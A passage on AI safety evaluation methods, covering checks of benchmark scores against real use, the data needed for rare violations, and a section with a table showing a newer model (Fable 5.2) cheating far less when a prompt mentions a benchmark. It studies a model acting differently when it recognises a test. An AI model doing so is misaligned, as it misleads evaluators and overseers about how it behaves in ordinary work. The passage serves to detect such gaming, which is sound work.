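The most direct check is to compare a test score with the model's behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A developer could take real requests from its records and present them again in the test's format. If the model gave unsafe answers to 3% of the originals but only 1% of the reformatted ones, the developer would know that the format affected the result.

This check requires a lot of data when violations are rare. If experts read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no violations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 0.1%. If the true rate were one in 100,000, they would have to read a million conversations to find about ten violations. An automated grader could select suspicious conversations for them, but it would miss some violations, and privacy rules may restrict who can read the conversations. The check also comes too late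 to prevent harm that occurs soon after release.

Rates from real use are also hard to compare between developers. Suppose two companies offer the same model, and it gives a violating answer to 5% of harmful requests. If users make a harmful request in one of every 1,000 conversations at the first company and one of every 100 at the second, the second will find ten times as many violations per conversation, even though the model is equally safe. A developer can use data from real use to check whether its own test is misleading, but comparing developers still requires a common set of requests.

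### A new model and an old reference

An archived reference model would not reveal that a newer model had begun to recognise the test. The reference would keep giving the same score, and the laboratory would correctly conclude that its prompts, software and grader had not changed. The results from peralice illustrate the problem if Fable 5.1 serves as the reference for Fable 5.2:

| Prompt | Fable 5.1 cheats | Fable 5.2 cheats | Ratio of 5.2 to 5.1 |
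|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line about a benchmark | 57% | 34% | 0.60 |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 0.13 |

The reference's score changes by only four points, so a laboratory that tried both prompts on the reference alone would conclude that the line hardly mattered. But the newer model's ratio changes by a factor of more than four, which on AILuminate's scale would raise a grade from Good to Very Good. This is the commutability problem again, because dividing by the reference's score cannot remove an effect that barely changes that score. Using a panel of nine old models instead of one would not help if none of them responded to the clue.

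The laboratory would have to vary the clues that suggest a test separately for each new model. It could give the model the same requests in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and report both rates. Equal rates would show only that the clues the laboratory varied made no difference. If both versions used the same invented company, for instance, and the model treated the company's name as a sign of a test, the rates could be equal and still misrepresent how the model behaves in ordinary work.
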